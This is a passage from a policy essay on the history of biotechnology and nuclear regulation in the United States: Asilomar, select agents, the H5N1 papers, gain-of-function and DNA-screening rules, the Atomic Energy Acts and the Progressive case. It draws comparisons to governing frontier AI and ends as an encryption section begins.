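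By then researchers wanted to release engineered organisms outdoors, such as bacteria that would protect crops from frost. The NIH committee had written its rules for laboratories. In 1984 the staff of a House subcommittee led by Al Gore reported that federal agencies lacked the expertise to judge such releases. The White House science office answered in June 1986 with the Coordinated Framework for Regulation of Biotechnology, which created neither a new law nor a new agency. It divided the products among three existing bodies according to their use:

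- The FDA took drugs, human vaccines, medical devices and most foods.
- The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) took pesticides, including living ones, and new microbes for industrial use.
- The Department of Agriculture (USDA) took plants that might harm crops, as well as vaccines for animals.

One product can need review by all three agencies. For maize that makes its own insecticide, the USDA looks at whether the plant could become a pest, the EPA at the insecticide, and the FDA at the food.

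The Framework held that the danger of an organism depends on what it does and where people use it, and much less on how they made it. Insulin from engineered bacteria can be identical to insulin from a human pancreas. Conversely, American breeders produced the Lenape potato in the 1960s by ordinary crossing, and growers had to abandon it because it contained too much of a natural poison. Regulating products was also practical, because the existing statutes already covered them and the White House could use those statutes without returning to a Congress that had failed to pass twelve bills. American regulators have never followed the principle completely. The EPA, for example, counts a microbe as new if it combines DNA from different genera, which depends partly on how it was made. The European Community chose the opposite course in 1990 and wrote special laws for genetically modified organisms.

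### How a biotech drug reaches the market

A company that wants to test a new drug on people in the United States first sends the FDA its animal results, its manufacturing methods and a plan for the trial. The trial may begin if the agency does not object within 30 days and an ethics committee agrees. Phase 1 usually involves a few dozen people and is used to find a safe dose. Phase 2 tests the drug on up to a few hundred patients to see whether it seems to work. In phase 3, hundreds or thousands of patients typically receive either the drug or a comparison treatment, and the company has to show that the benefits outweigh the harms.

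The company then applies for permission to sell the drug. The FDA takes 60 days to check that the application is complete and aims to decide within another ten months, or six for a drug that may offer a major advance. It may inspect the factory and ask outside experts for advice in public. In 2025 it began to publish its refusal letters, which companies had usually kept private. A company that receives one can fix the problems and apply again, appeal to more senior officials, or request a hearing and then go to court. Most choose to fix the problems, since judges are reluctant to overrule the agency on science.

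Developing a drug under these rules is slow and expensive. The industry group BIO and its research partners calculated in 2021 that a successful drug took 10.5 years on average from the start of phase 1 to approval, and that only about 8 per cent of the drugs that entered phase 1 were approved. Mulcahy and colleagues at RAND, a research institute, estimated in 2025 that the median cost of developing a new drug was $708 million, counting failures and the cost of capital. A few very expensive drugs raised the mean to $1.3 billion. Regulation accounts for only part of this cost, because a careful company would run some of these trials anyway to find out whether its drug worked.

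Companies got a lot in return. The FDA took only about five months to approve Genentech's human insulin, sold by Eli Lilly, in October 1982. The agency had supervised animal insulin for decades, experience that would be missing in the country Dean Ball imagines, which has no such agency. Investors could estimate how long approval would take and what evidence would be enough. Approval also reassured doctors, who would otherwise have had to trust the word of a company that had never sold a drug.

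### Who controlled what, and who had leverage

In 1974 the restrictions covered a short list of experiments. By 1976 they covered conditions in laboratories, and by 1986 mainly the sale of products and the release of organisms. The scientists themselves, a funding agency, a city council and three civilian regulators all set restrictions during this period. They mostly worked in public, through hearings and published rules, although civilian bodies can be high-handed too. In the 1980s the consulting firm Arthur D. Little challenged a Cambridge ban on storing toxic chemicals that it was studying for the Defense Department. The highest court in Massachusetts upheld the ban despite the Pentagon's interest in the work, and held that the city's health authorities did not have to give reasons for it.

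For private firms, regulation mainly meant delay, safety equipment and, later, clinical trials. They kept their staff, their patents and their choice of customers. Their leverage came from jobs and taxes, which Cambridge badly needed after losing much of its manufacturing. Before a vote on the Genetics Institute's new site, Vellucci privately told the company's chief executive that he would "roast" him in public but wanted the company in the city. Biogen could threaten to go elsewhere, but the threat was not very convincing because its scientists wanted to be close to Harvard and MIT. Neither side could do the other catastrophic harm, which made it much easier to bargain over sewage and inspections.

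Critics objected from the start that the scientists were setting rules for themselves. In an open letter to the Asilomar meeting, Science for the People argued that molecular biologists could not regulate the field wisely on their own. The biochemist Erwin Chargaff saw a conflict of interest in letting the NIH regulate research it also funded. Some of the scientists also had money at stake. In November 1974 Stanford University applied for a patent on the basic method of gene splicing, naming Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer as inventors. Both had signed the letter calling for the pause, and few people at Asilomar knew about the application.

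The fears of 1974 turned out to be exaggerated, and no engineered laboratory strain caused an epidemic in the following decades. This is better evidence for the molecular biologists' conclusion than for their procedure, since they would have had the same interests if the danger had been real. The narrow membership also hurt the scientists. Fredrickson regretted that so few infection experts had helped write the first guidelines, because they could have said early that many of the restrictions were unnecessary.

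### What Asilomar left out

Baltimore opened the Asilomar meeting by ruling out discussion of human genetic engineering and biological weapons. He said recombinant DNA might be "the most potent technology for biological warfare", but that the meeting was not designed to deal with that. One working group wanted the final statement to call for a treaty against engineering microbes for military use. *The Curious Incident of Crick in the Night-Time and Other Asilomar Enigmas* (Cobb, 2025) recounts that the organisers dropped the passage because some participants saw it as a threat to free inquiry. Berg replaced it with a vaguer sentence saying that some experiments should not be done with the containment then available.

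The Biological Weapons Convention, which forbids states to develop, produce or stockpile biological weapons, took effect on 26 March 1975, a month after the meeting. An official of the US arms control agency telephoned Baltimore afterwards to tell him that the treaty already covered new kinds of weapon. In 1980 the member states confirmed that this included weapons made with recombinant DNA.

The convention may help to explain why American security agencies had so little part in regulating genetic engineering. President Nixon had given up the country's biological weapons in 1969, so the Pentagon had no lawful biological weapons programme to protect. The organisers had not sought official government representatives, and they had defined the danger as an accident in well-intentioned research. The technique had already been published, and scientists in several countries were using it, so secrecy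 would have come too late. American law later treated the possession of certain dangerous pathogens as a security matter, but it listed them individually and left gene splicing in general to the civilian agencies.

The Biological Weapons Convention had no inspection system. On the last day at Asilomar, a spokesman for the Soviet delegates told the meeting that scientists could remain united in a politically divided world. His government had already begun a secret programme, code-named Ferment, to make weapons with recombinant DNA.

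## Dangerous pathogens: the part of biotechnology that states treat as a security matter

For twenty years after Asilomar, the US government did little about the deliberate misuse of organisms from ordinary laboratories. In 1995 Larry Wayne Harris, a microbiologist in Ohio with ties to a white supremacist group, ordered plague bacteria by mail from a commercial supplier. Owning them was legal, so prosecutors charged him with fraud for misrepresenting his laboratory. Congress then required laboratories to register before they sent dangerous organisms to one another, but people could still keep such organisms without telling anyone.

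In the autumn of 2001 someone posted anthrax spores to two senators and several news organisations, and five people died. Within two years, American scientists needed FBI clearance to work with anthrax. In biotechnology, governments now treat listed organisms, certain experiments and foreign suppliers as security matters, but they seldom treat the existence of a domestic company as one.

### The select agent programme

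The United States keeps a list of pathogens and toxins, called select agents, that only registered facilities with vetted staff may possess. The list has roughly 60 entries, including anthrax, plague and the Ebola virus. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) oversees those that threaten people, and the Department of Agriculture oversees those that threaten animals and crops. Congress created the present system in the Bioterrorism Act of June 2002, and the first detailed rules followed that December.

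A laboratory that wants to keep a listed organism must first register with the agency, stating what it will store, in which rooms and for what purpose, and submit security and emergency plans. The FBI then checks everyone who would have access, using fingerprints and criminal, immigration and terrorism records. The law excludes, among others, people with serious criminal convictions and users of illegal drugs. Anyone the agency turns away can appeal. The Justice Department's Office of the Inspector General found that the checks applied a clear standard but were slow at first. In November 2003 the agencies had to allow provisional certificates because the Justice Department needed more time, according to vLex's copy of a later rule.

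Inspectors from the Federal Select Agent Program visit laboratories before the work starts and regularly afterwards. In 2024 they made 196 inspections. That year the program had 8,902 active clearances and denied access to 18 people. A laboratory that breaks the rules can face a fine or an immediate halt to its work, and keeping a select agent without registration is punishable by up to five years in prison. In 2007 the CDC halted all select agent research at Texas A&M University, which had failed to report that a worker had caught brucellosis. The university later paid a $1 million fine.

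In 2010 the FBI concluded that the anthrax letters had come from Bruce Ivins, who studied anthrax vaccines at an army laboratory in Maryland. He had killed himself in 2008 before prosecutors could charge him. A National Academy of Sciences panel later found that the genetic evidence alone could not prove where the spores came from. If the FBI was right, the attacker was a government scientist with permission to handle anthrax. In 2010 President Obama ordered stricter rules for the most dangerous agents, and laboratories must now keep assessing whether the people who handle them are reliable.

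The Congressional Research Service found in July 2026 that no other single federal law enforces biosafety and biosecurity, according to Legis1 (2026). This gap had already surfaced in 2022, when a city inspector in Reedley, California, noticed a garden hose running into a supposedly empty warehouse. Inside was an unlicensed laboratory with nearly a thousand mice and vials labelled with the names of infectious diseases. The CDC reported no sign of select agents, and prosecutors charged the operator with selling misbranded test kits, an offence under product law.

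### The bird flu papers of 2011 and 2012

The select agent rules cover who may hold an organism, but not what a scientist may publish about it. In 2011 two NIH-funded teams altered the H5N1 bird flu virus so that it could spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. Ron Fouchier led one team at Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka led the other at the University of Wisconsin. H5N1 had killed more than half of the people known to have caught it, but it rarely spread between people. Both teams wanted to know whether it could evolve to do so.

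The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, a panel of experts that advises the US government, read the papers before publication. In December 2011 it recommended that *Science* and *Nature* publish the conclusions but leave out the details that would let others repeat the work. The government passed this on as a request because it had no power to order the cuts. It can generally classify only information it owns or controls, and it had paid for this research as open science. The journals were willing to consider cuts if scientists with a good reason could still get the full papers, but officials never found a workable way to choose those scientists. Withheld details might also have fallen under export control, since American rules exempt basic research only if the researchers are free to publish it.

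In January 2012 Fouchier, Kawaoka and 37 other flu researchers announced a 60-day pause in such experiments, but it lasted a year. In March the board read revised papers and reversed itself, unanimously on Kawaoka's and by 12 votes to 6 on Fouchier's. Fouchier had made clear that ferrets did not die from catching his virus through the air, although many people had assumed they did. Michael Osterholm, a board member who voted against Fouchier's paper, complained that officials had arranged the meeting to produce the result they wanted.

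Fouchier also needed permission from his own government, which told him that sending the revised manuscript to *Science* in Washington would be an export. European law requires a licence to export the know-how for producing listed pathogens, with exceptions for basic research and information already public. Fouchier first said he would publish without a licence, risking up to six years in prison, and then applied under protest. The government granted the licence in April 2012, and *Science* published the paper in June. American officials used the same kind of export law against two of Anthropic's AI models in June 2026.

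Erasmus Medical Center went to court, arguing that Ron Fouchier had never needed an export licence to publish his H5N1 paper. In September 2013, judges in Haarlem ruled for the government because the work had a practical aim, and so was not basic research, and because it went beyond what others had already published. In July 2015, the appeal court in Amsterdam set that ruling aside on procedural grounds, without deciding whether a biologist needs the state's permission to publish such a paper. The Dutch government had asserted its authority to require a licence, but the published paper included every detail that the American biosecurity board had wanted to withhold.

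### Control through research money

American officials had more power over grants than over journals. In October 2014, after CDC laboratories had mishandled anthrax and bird flu, the Obama administration paused funding for experiments that might make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous, known as gain-of-function research. Fears that such research could accidentally cause a pandemic were mainstream before COVID-19 made the subject partisan (Reason, 2025). The first Trump administration replaced the pause with case-by-case review in 2017, and the Biden administration wrote a broader policy that was to take effect on 6 May 2025.

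President Trump stopped the policy the day before it was due to take effect. In his order, *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research* (White House, 2025), he accused the Biden administration of "insufficient levels of oversight", suspended funding for dangerous gain-of-function research and called for a new policy within 120 days. The NIH told scientists to look for such research in their own projects. Four days after the order, no other federal agency had told its grant holders what to do, according to the Congressional Research Service (2025).

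The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, dated 20 July 2026, took more than fourteen months to appear. It bans federal funding for research with any of seven kinds of outcome, such as making a pathogen spread more easily or resist treatment. Borderline projects go to a single review board whose members must include experts in law enforcement and national security. Agency heads can ask for a faster review if a project is critical to national security. A scientist whose experiment unexpectedly produces a forbidden result must stop and report it within 24 hours, or risk losing federal funds for up to five years. Institutions that falsely certify their projects may also be liable under the False Claims Act, the main US law against defrauding the government, according to Mondaq's *New Federal Policy Prohibits Certain Gain-of-Function Research And Restricts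 Certain International Projects*.

The new US government policy bars only federal funding for experiments like Fouchier's and Kawaoka's, though Wain-Hobson, who welcomes it in *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research*, reads it as barring the experiments themselves. A company that takes no federal money may still do them, and according to the policy's first footnote, stopping everyone would take a new statute. For now, the government "strongly" encourages such companies to adopt equivalent safeguards and warns that refusing may count against them if they later seek federal money.

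Earlier American policies mostly relied on lists of pathogens, but the new one can apply to any pathogen if the research might do serious harm. The epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, who has long wanted tighter control, thinks officials could apply it too loosely or too strictly, according to Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a Chinese news feature. In the same article, Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity expert at Johns Hopkins, says the policy is meant to discourage all infectious disease research. That intent is hard to prove, but the effect is plausible. A list lets scientists know in advance whether the rules apply to them, though it will always miss organisms that nobody has made yet. Regulators who tried to list dangerous AI abilities would face the same problem.

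Forty of the projects suspended in 2025 were still on hold when the new policy came out. About half of them were on tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable. The suspension lasts until agencies have issued their guidance and set up the review board. The policy's deadlines were October 2026 for the board and November 2026 for the detailed guidance, and research institutions have until mid-January 2027 to form their own review committees.

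### Screening orders for DNA

Companies that make DNA to order could supply part of a listed pathogen without handling the pathogen. Most large suppliers therefore compare each order with sequences from dangerous organisms and check who the customer is. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (2026) describes how screening began with voluntary government guidance in 2010 and became a condition of federal funding under President Biden. Under the April 2024 framework, scientists with federal grants were to buy only from suppliers that screened, as ASPR's *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* explains.

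Trump's order of May 2025 gave officials 90 days to revise or replace that framework. More than 400 days later, Senator Ossoff's office (2026) wrote to ask whether they had done so. A stricter standard fell due on 13 October 2026. It requires suppliers to catch sequences that are dangerous because of what they do, even if they don't resemble anything on a government list. Shortly before that date, Ram (2026) noted in *New DNA Screening Standard Has No Clear Playbook* that officials had not published the guidance they had promised on how companies should apply the standard.

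According to NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, a new DNA screening policy was out by mid-November, but it covers only federally funded science. NTI, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, wants Congress to extend screening rules to everyone else. A bill that Senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar introduced in January 2026 would have the Commerce Department require all gene synthesis companies to screen orders and customers, according to Mondaq's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework*.

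Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, lists industry support among the reasons mandatory screening has political momentum. Companies that already screen have a commercial reason to support a mandate, because they pay for checks that their rivals can skip. Hopkins also expects foreign suppliers to adopt American rules to keep their American customers, even without a treaty.

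### Foreign suppliers

In April 2025 the National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology, which Congress created, published the most sweeping American argument yet for treating biotechnology as a security matter. It imagined China discovering a cure for cancer and withholding it from the United States during a crisis over Taiwan. It also warned of genetically enhanced Chinese soldiers, on much thinner evidence. The commission asked Congress to spend at least $15 billion on the sector over five years, exempt familiar products from unnecessary regulation, and restrict Chinese suppliers. It did not want the government to take control of American biotechnology companies, which stand to gain a good deal from this kind of security argument. National Law Review's *Bipartisan, Bicameral Bills Would Designate Biotechnology and Biomanufacturing as Critical Infrastructure* reports that the commission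 announced two bills, introduced by members of Congress in September 2026, to protect biotechnology as critical infrastructure.

The BIOSECURE Act, which Trump signed on 18 December 2025, will stop federal agencies from buying from "biotechnology companies of concern" and from paying for work that relies on their equipment or services. An earlier bill failed partly because of worries about due process for the companies it targeted, according to Morrison Foerster (2025). The final law names no companies. It covers any biotechnology firm on the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies, and the White House budget office can add others. A company that is not on the Pentagon's list can contest its designation before it becomes public (Arnold & Porter, *The BIOSECURE Act Becomes Law in the United States*, 2025).

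None of this was in force by late November 2026. The budget office's first list is due by 18 December, and the prohibitions may not begin until mid to late 2028, according to Legal 500's *The Double Helix Bind* (2026). In October, however, the Department of Homeland Security banned imports from three companies of China's BGI Group over ties to forced labour, according to the House Select Committee on the CCP's *DHS Bans Imports From Three Chinese Genomic Companies* (2026). The Treasury also proposed to bar Americans from investing in many Chinese biotechnology companies. Arnold & Porter's *U.S. Treasury Department And China’s MOFCOM Propose Restrictions On Biotechnology Transactions* (2026) says the department's limited explanation may lead to a narrower rule or a lawsuit.

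The Pentagon put WuXi AppTec, a Chinese company that develops and makes drugs for other firms, on its list on 8 June 2026, and the company sued three days later. Customers and suppliers cancelled contracts, even though the listing restricted only the Pentagon's own purchases. On 7 August Judge James Boasberg blocked the listing for lack of evidence, according to NDTV's *US Court Bars Pentagon From Adding WuXi AppTec To China Military List*. The Pentagon removed the company in November but may list it again on new grounds. Courts can evidently check a security designation within two months, at least when the government's evidence is weak, but WuXi AppTec still lost customers before the ruling.

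### Biopreparat and the limits of state control

Most of these rules treat private people as the danger and rely on the state to restrain them. But the Soviet Union helped to draft the Biological Weapons Convention and then ran the largest biological weapons programme in history. Much of it was inside Biopreparat, an organisation founded in the early 1970s that officially made medicines and vaccines for civilians. It did make some, which helped to hide the weapons work. Biopreparat eventually employed tens of thousands of people at dozens of sites.

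Soviet officials blamed the anthrax deaths at Sverdlovsk on tainted meat, and some leading American scientists believed them. Western governments got firm evidence about Biopreparat only in 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran one of its institutes in Leningrad, defected to Britain. President Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the Soviet Union had run a biological weapons programme.

Inspection would have been hard even with Soviet cooperation. A tank that grows bacteria for a vaccine can also grow them for a weapon, and a tiny sample is enough to grow a new stock, so inspectors can't account for bacteria as they account for uranium. The convention's members spent six years negotiating an inspection system, but the Bush administration rejected the draft in July 2001, and the convention still has no inspectorate. The administration argued that inspections would not catch cheats and would expose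 American biodefence work and the trade secrets of biotechnology companies. The American drug industry had also lobbied against intrusive visits.

Open governments make serious mistakes too. In 2015 a private laboratory in Maryland discovered that a sample from Dugway Proving Ground, an army site in Utah, contained live anthrax spores instead of dead ones. Investigators found that Dugway's supposedly dead anthrax had reached nearly 200 laboratories over about a decade. Taking dangerous research away from companies would not have prevented this, or anything that happened at Biopreparat.

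### What a biotechnology company loses

These rules hardly affect a company unless it handles a listed organism, runs a suspect experiment or uses a Chinese supplier. A company that makes an anthrax vaccine, for example, gives up some control over whom it employs, who enters its laboratories and what it sends abroad, and inspectors can halt the work. But it keeps its patents and profits, and the rest of its business can carry on.

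The cost can still be high. Dias and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University calculated in 2010 that each published paper on anthrax or Ebola took two to five times as much research money after the new laws. The consequences may be worse for individuals than for institutions. In 2003 Thomas Butler, a plague researcher at Texas Tech University, reported 30 vials of plague bacteria missing, and the FBI then investigated him. A jury acquitted him of lying to the agents about the vials but convicted him of sending plague samples to Tanzania without the right permit, and of financial offences unrelated to the vials. He went to prison for two years.

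Health and agriculture officials run the select agent programme with the FBI's help, while research funders, export licensing officials and the Pentagon handle other controls. Most of the rules are public, and people can often appeal or sue, so even this part of biotechnology resembles FDA regulation more than section 1's definition of security treatment would suggest. The Pentagon's listing of WuXi came closest to that definition, because the company had to fight it after the damage had begun.

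A single laboratory has very little leverage against an agency that can close it. Scientists as a group have more, because governments need them to make vaccines and cannot recall a method once enough people have read it. WuXi has leverage because American drug companies depend on it. In a 2024 industry survey of 124 biopharmaceutical companies, 79 per cent used at least one Chinese manufacturer, and American firms have estimated that replacing WuXi alone would take them at least eight years. Congress therefore let many existing contracts continue for five years after the BIOSECURE prohibitions begin, which could be until about 2033.

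## Nuclear energy after 1946: a state monopoly worked by private contractors

Between 1946 and 1964, American law barred private individuals and firms from owning plutonium or enriched uranium. Private companies still did most of the nuclear work, in government-owned plants. These ownership rules were much stricter than those for anthrax today. A company that grows anthrax for a vaccine must register and have its staff vetted, but it owns the anthrax.

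### What Congress took in 1946

The *Atomic Energy Act of 1946* transferred the U.S. wartime bomb project to a new civilian body, the Atomic Energy Commission. The Commission became the owner of all fissile material in the country, meaning material that can sustain a nuclear chain reaction. It also became the sole owner of the plants that made this material, except for research facilities too small to produce enough for a bomb in a reasonable time. Private owners of fissile material would receive compensation, and after 60 days possessing any without permission would be a crime. Uranium ore could stay in private hands, but once it was mined, nobody could sell or export more than trivial amounts without a licence.

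The Act also abolished patents on inventions that were useful only for making fissile material or atomic weapons. Anyone who invented something useful in either field had to describe it to the Commission or the Patent Office, usually within 60 days. Enrico Fermi and his colleagues had patented a method of slowing neutrons before the war, and in 1953 the government paid $300,000 for the rights.

The 1946 Act created a category called restricted data, which covered "all data" about making atomic weapons, producing fissile material or using that material for power, unless the Commission had decided that publication would do no harm. On the usual reading, such information is secret from the moment it exists, whoever creates it, whereas a document ordinarily becomes secret only when an official decides that it should be. A student who worked out a bomb design in a notebook would be holding restricted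 data even if no official knew about it. The government can keep other inventions secret too, but only by issuing an order. People who passed on restricted data with intent to injure the United States could face the death penalty.

Congress did all this without putting the armed forces in charge, so treating a technology as a security matter evidently doesn't require a security agency to run it. Five civilian commissioners ran the programme, and a committee of military officers could take its disagreements with them to the secretaries of war and the navy, and through them to the president.

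### Companies in government plants

The Department of Energy's *DuPont Company* describes how the contractor system began. In the autumn of 1942, General Leslie Groves asked DuPont, a chemical firm with a great deal of experience building explosives factories, to make plutonium for the bomb. DuPont's engineers thought regular production by 1945 was unlikely. Critics had also called the company a merchant of death for its profits in the First World War. It agreed to build and run the plant at Hanford, in Washington State, for its costs plus a fee of one dollar. The government would receive all patents and cover any losses or liabilities. In return, DuPont insisted on complete control of the work.

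The secretary of war pleaded with DuPont to stay at Hanford, but it left in 1946 and General Electric took over. Four years later the Commission asked DuPont to build new reactors at Savannah River, in South Carolina. DuPont's president, Crawford Greenewalt, demanded full responsibility for the project and a letter from President Truman confirming its importance to national security. Time's *How to Make a Buck* reports that DuPont's fee was again one dollar, and that the government was then pursuing three antitrust suits to break up the company. DuPont ran Savannah River until 1989.

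Other contractors earned more. During the war, Union Carbide received about $75,000 a month for running a uranium enrichment plant at Oak Ridge, Tennessee. The Atomic Energy Commission (1951) reported that it had chosen the company to run a second enrichment plant, in Kentucky. General Electric and Westinghouse gained even more in the long run, because their government reactor work helped them become the leading American builders of nuclear power stations.

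Ramey, in *Economy in Government Contracting*, describes the division of labour as a commissioner saw it in the 1960s. The Commission decided what to do and the contractor decided how. He compares them to a board of directors and a manager. The Commission had only about 7,000 employees, while contractors managed government plant and property worth about $8 billion. But the Commission also had considerable control over how the work was done. It had to approve most subcontracts above $10,000 and any salary above $25,000. The president set how much fissile material to produce each year, and nobody could see restricted data until the FBI had investigated them. Contractors also couldn't sell the product to anyone else.

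Ramey conceded that a fixed fee gave contractors no profit motive to save money, but he thought it made the plants safer because the companies had no reason to skimp on safety. Rocky Flats, a plant in Colorado that shaped plutonium for bombs, nevertheless had a poor safety record. Dow Chemical ran it for more than twenty years. According to the Atomic Energy Commission's *Modification No. 104*, Dow's contract included an indemnity against nuclear hazards. Serious plutonium fires broke out at the plant in 1957 and 1969. The FBI raided it in 1989, and Rockwell, which had taken over from Dow, later pleaded guilty to environmental crimes. Secrecy and the lack of an outside regulator probably outweighed the benefits of the fixed fee.

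From 1990 thousands of people who had lived near Hanford sued DuPont, General Electric and other contractors over radioactive releases. A federal appeals court ruled that working for the government did not exempt the companies from liability. The government then bore the cost under the indemnities it had promised them.

### Private power stations after 1954

By 1954 the Soviet Union and Britain had tested atomic bombs, so the monopoly no longer kept the main secret from other powers. American companies had told the Commission in 1950 that they would like to finance reactors that made both electricity and plutonium. The *Atomic Energy Act of 1954* let private companies own and run reactors under licence, but the government kept ownership of the fissile material inside them. Utilities leased their fuel until a 1964 law allowed them to buy it.

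Congress also reopened most of the field to patents, but kept the ban for inventions useful only in atomic weapons. The state kept bombs, the plants that made them, and uranium enrichment, which it did not privatise until 1998. *Federal Contractor Liability* (2011), a law journal article about Hanford, points out that the 1954 Act encouraged companies to take part without giving them control.

The new system for power stations came to look much like drug law. A company applied for a permit to build and later for a licence to operate, and its opponents could ask for a hearing and then sue. Several labour unions took their objection to a reactor near Detroit to the Supreme Court, which upheld the permit in 1961. But drug makers never got anything like the Price-Anderson Act of 1957. Private insurers would cover only $60 million of damage per reactor, so Congress added $500 million of public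 money and freed the industry from liability above the total. In 1975 the government split the Atomic Energy Commission in two because it had been both promoting and regulating nuclear power. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission took over licensing, and the weapons work eventually went to the Department of Energy.

### The hydrogen bomb article

In 1978 *The Progressive*, a small left-wing magazine, asked Howard Morland to write about secrecy in the nuclear weapons industry. Morland was a freelance journalist with an economics degree and a few college courses in science. He had no security clearance and had never had access to classified weapons documents. He spent six months reading public sources, touring weapons plants with official permission and interviewing people, and figured out roughly how a hydrogen bomb works. The editors thought publishing the design would show that official secrecy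 was futile.

In February 1979 the managing editor sent the draft to the Department of Energy and asked it to check the technical details. Officials replied that much of the article was restricted data and offered to help rewrite those passages. The magazine refused, and the government sued.

In *United States v. Progressive, Inc* (1979), the federal judge Robert Warren explains why he stopped a magazine from publishing an article about the hydrogen bomb. He doubted that the article was a do-it-yourself guide, because building the bomb also takes a large industry and many skilled people. But he found that it contained essential concepts that were not public and could help a medium-sized country build a bomb sooner. He based his decision on what he called the "disparity of risk". If he wrongly silenced the magazine, the error could be corrected later, but wrongly allowing publication might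 contribute to a nuclear war. He proposed that mediators settle the dispute. When the parties did not agree, he issued a preliminary injunction on 26 March, the first of its kind in American history as far as he knew.

The disparity of risk may be too powerful an argument, because any government could use it against any publication that slightly raised the chance of a catastrophe. Warren did not try to estimate how much this article raised it. He could rely on a statute, which the government had lacked when it tried to suppress the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, in 1971. But he wrote that the danger would have justified an injunction even without the statute.

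The case was awkward for both sides. The magazine's lawyers accepted security clearances, so they could see the secret evidence but not discuss it with their clients. The government had to explain why the article was dangerous, which more or less confirmed that Morland had the design right. Scientists at a government laboratory complained about this in a letter to a senator. The Department of Energy classified the letter, and a student newspaper in Berkeley printed it anyway.

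Meanwhile, a researcher for the American Civil Liberties Union found a report containing detailed bomb designs on the open shelves of the Los Alamos library. Warren would not lift the injunction, since the government had declassified the report by mistake. Then Chuck Hansen, a computer programmer who collected information about nuclear weapons as a hobby, wrote a long letter that included his own bomb design. A newspaper in Madison, Wisconsin, published it on 16 September. The government abandoned the case, and the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Seventh Circuit dismissed it on 1 October. Morland's article came out in November, and nobody was prosecuted.

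Parker (2009) writes in *United States v. Progressive Inc. (W.D. Wis.) (1979)* that Warren's opinion still provides precedent for decisions about classified information. The precedent is weak because no other judge has to follow a preliminary ruling by a trial court, and the appeals court never decided whether Warren was right. So it remains unclear whether the government may suppress a secret that a private citizen has worked out without its help. Congress left the restricted data rule in place, and officials can still invoke it.

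Officials have also applied the rule to a company. In the early 1970s KMS, a Michigan firm, wanted to spend its own money on laser fusion, a possible source of power whose physics overlaps with that of the hydrogen bomb. The Commission treated much of the work as restricted data and allowed KMS to go ahead only under an unpaid contract that imposed the Commission's security rules. KMS accepted, presumably because it would have lost the project in a long fight over the rule.

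### Who controlled the technology, and who had leverage

The government had more control over nuclear energy than in any of the biotechnology cases, and that control extended to knowledge that private people had produced on their own. Civilian commissioners were in charge at first, and the FBI checked staff. The Department of Energy and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission later divided the work. Power companies got published rules and hearings, while contractors and writers faced classified decisions they could only partly challenge.

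The government covered the contractors' costs and liabilities, so the arrangement cost them little money. But they gave up patents, customers and the right to talk about their work. Companies that might have built a private nuclear industry before 1954 had no chance to do so.

DuPont had leverage because the government thought nobody else could do the job as well. It used that leverage to get full control of construction and, in 1946, to leave. It could not have threatened to keep Hanford or its plutonium, because it owned neither. The magazine, which seemed to have no power against the Department of Energy, escaped the injunction because other people could find the same information, which made the injunction pointless.

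### Testing the comparison with AI

Thompson compared a frontier developer to a country with nuclear weapons. Comparing it to the nuclear industry is more useful for predicting what a government would do. How well that comparison works depends on five things.

The American government spent about $2 billion on the wartime bomb project, so in 1946 Congress was mostly deciding what to do with public property. Private investors and large technology companies have paid for most of the work on frontier AI models. To own these models, the government would have to buy or seize them, and the Constitution requires compensation for property it takes. The 1946 Act also provided for compensation, but there was hardly anyone to compensate. Proposals for a "Manhattan Project" for AI would avoid part of this problem by having the state pay for the next models, though it would probably still need the companies'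 staff and methods.

Uranium ore is fairly common, but turning it into bomb material takes an enormous plant. Advanced AI chips have a similar bottleneck. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes most of them, using machines that only the Dutch firm ASML can supply. Hendrycks and colleagues therefore want governments to track these chips much as they track fissile material. This is the strongest part of the analogy between nuclear material and AI, but it has limits. The United States owned its enrichment plants and doesn't own TSMC's factories in Taiwan. Chips also have millions of harmless uses, so a government could hardly declare itself the owner of them all. A thief can also copy model weights, which isn't possible with plutonium.

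Civilian and military uses are harder to separate in AI than in nuclear energy. The 1954 Act worked because fuel for an ordinary power station is far too weakly enriched to make a bomb. Even so, the separation has never been complete, because reactors make plutonium. India's first nuclear test, in 1974, used plutonium from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. In AI, the skill that lets a model repair software also lets it find flaws to attack. Developers can train a model to refuse some requests and keep the unrestricted version for trusted customers, but both versions have nearly the same weights, so AI has no good equivalent of low-enriched fuel.

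More than 100,000 people worked on the Manhattan Project, but very few of them understood the whole bomb. Even so, the secret lasted only until 1949, when the Soviet Union tested its own bomb, developed partly with information from spies. The basic methods of AI are already in published papers, and thousands of researchers in several countries know how to use them. A restricted data rule for AI would therefore come too late to protect those methods. It might still protect the newest training methods, which companies have become much less willing to publish, but their employees know these methods and change jobs often.

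Morland's article in *The Progressive* was useless without factories and fissile material, which is one reason its publication did no obvious harm. Using published model weights would require only computers. A judge who accepted Warren's reasoning would have a stronger case for blocking their publication than Warren had, but would have to act sooner, because an injunction can't recall a file once people have copied it.

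In 1946 there was almost no private nuclear industry for Congress to displace, but frontier AI developers already have shareholders, foreign customers and products that millions of people use every day. Taking over these companies would meet far more resistance than the 1946 Act did.

For this reason the contractor model seems easier to copy than the ownership rule. A government could own a set of weights and the data centre they ran in, and pay a company to operate them, while the company kept its other business. DuPont could accept such terms, and later leave, because it had other products to sell, such as nylon and paint. Google could likewise rely on its advertising business, but OpenAI and Anthropic have no comparable business outside AI.

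## Encryption, 1976 to 2000: a security claim that private developers largely defeated

Starting in 1976, academic cryptographers caused the National Security Agency (NSA) the same problem that Howard Morland later caused the Department of Energy, by working out secrets without the government's help. Encryption makes a message unreadable to anyone without the key, and the NSA wanted to limit who had strong encryption. By 2000 it had largely failed, and American companies could sell strong encryption in nearly every country.

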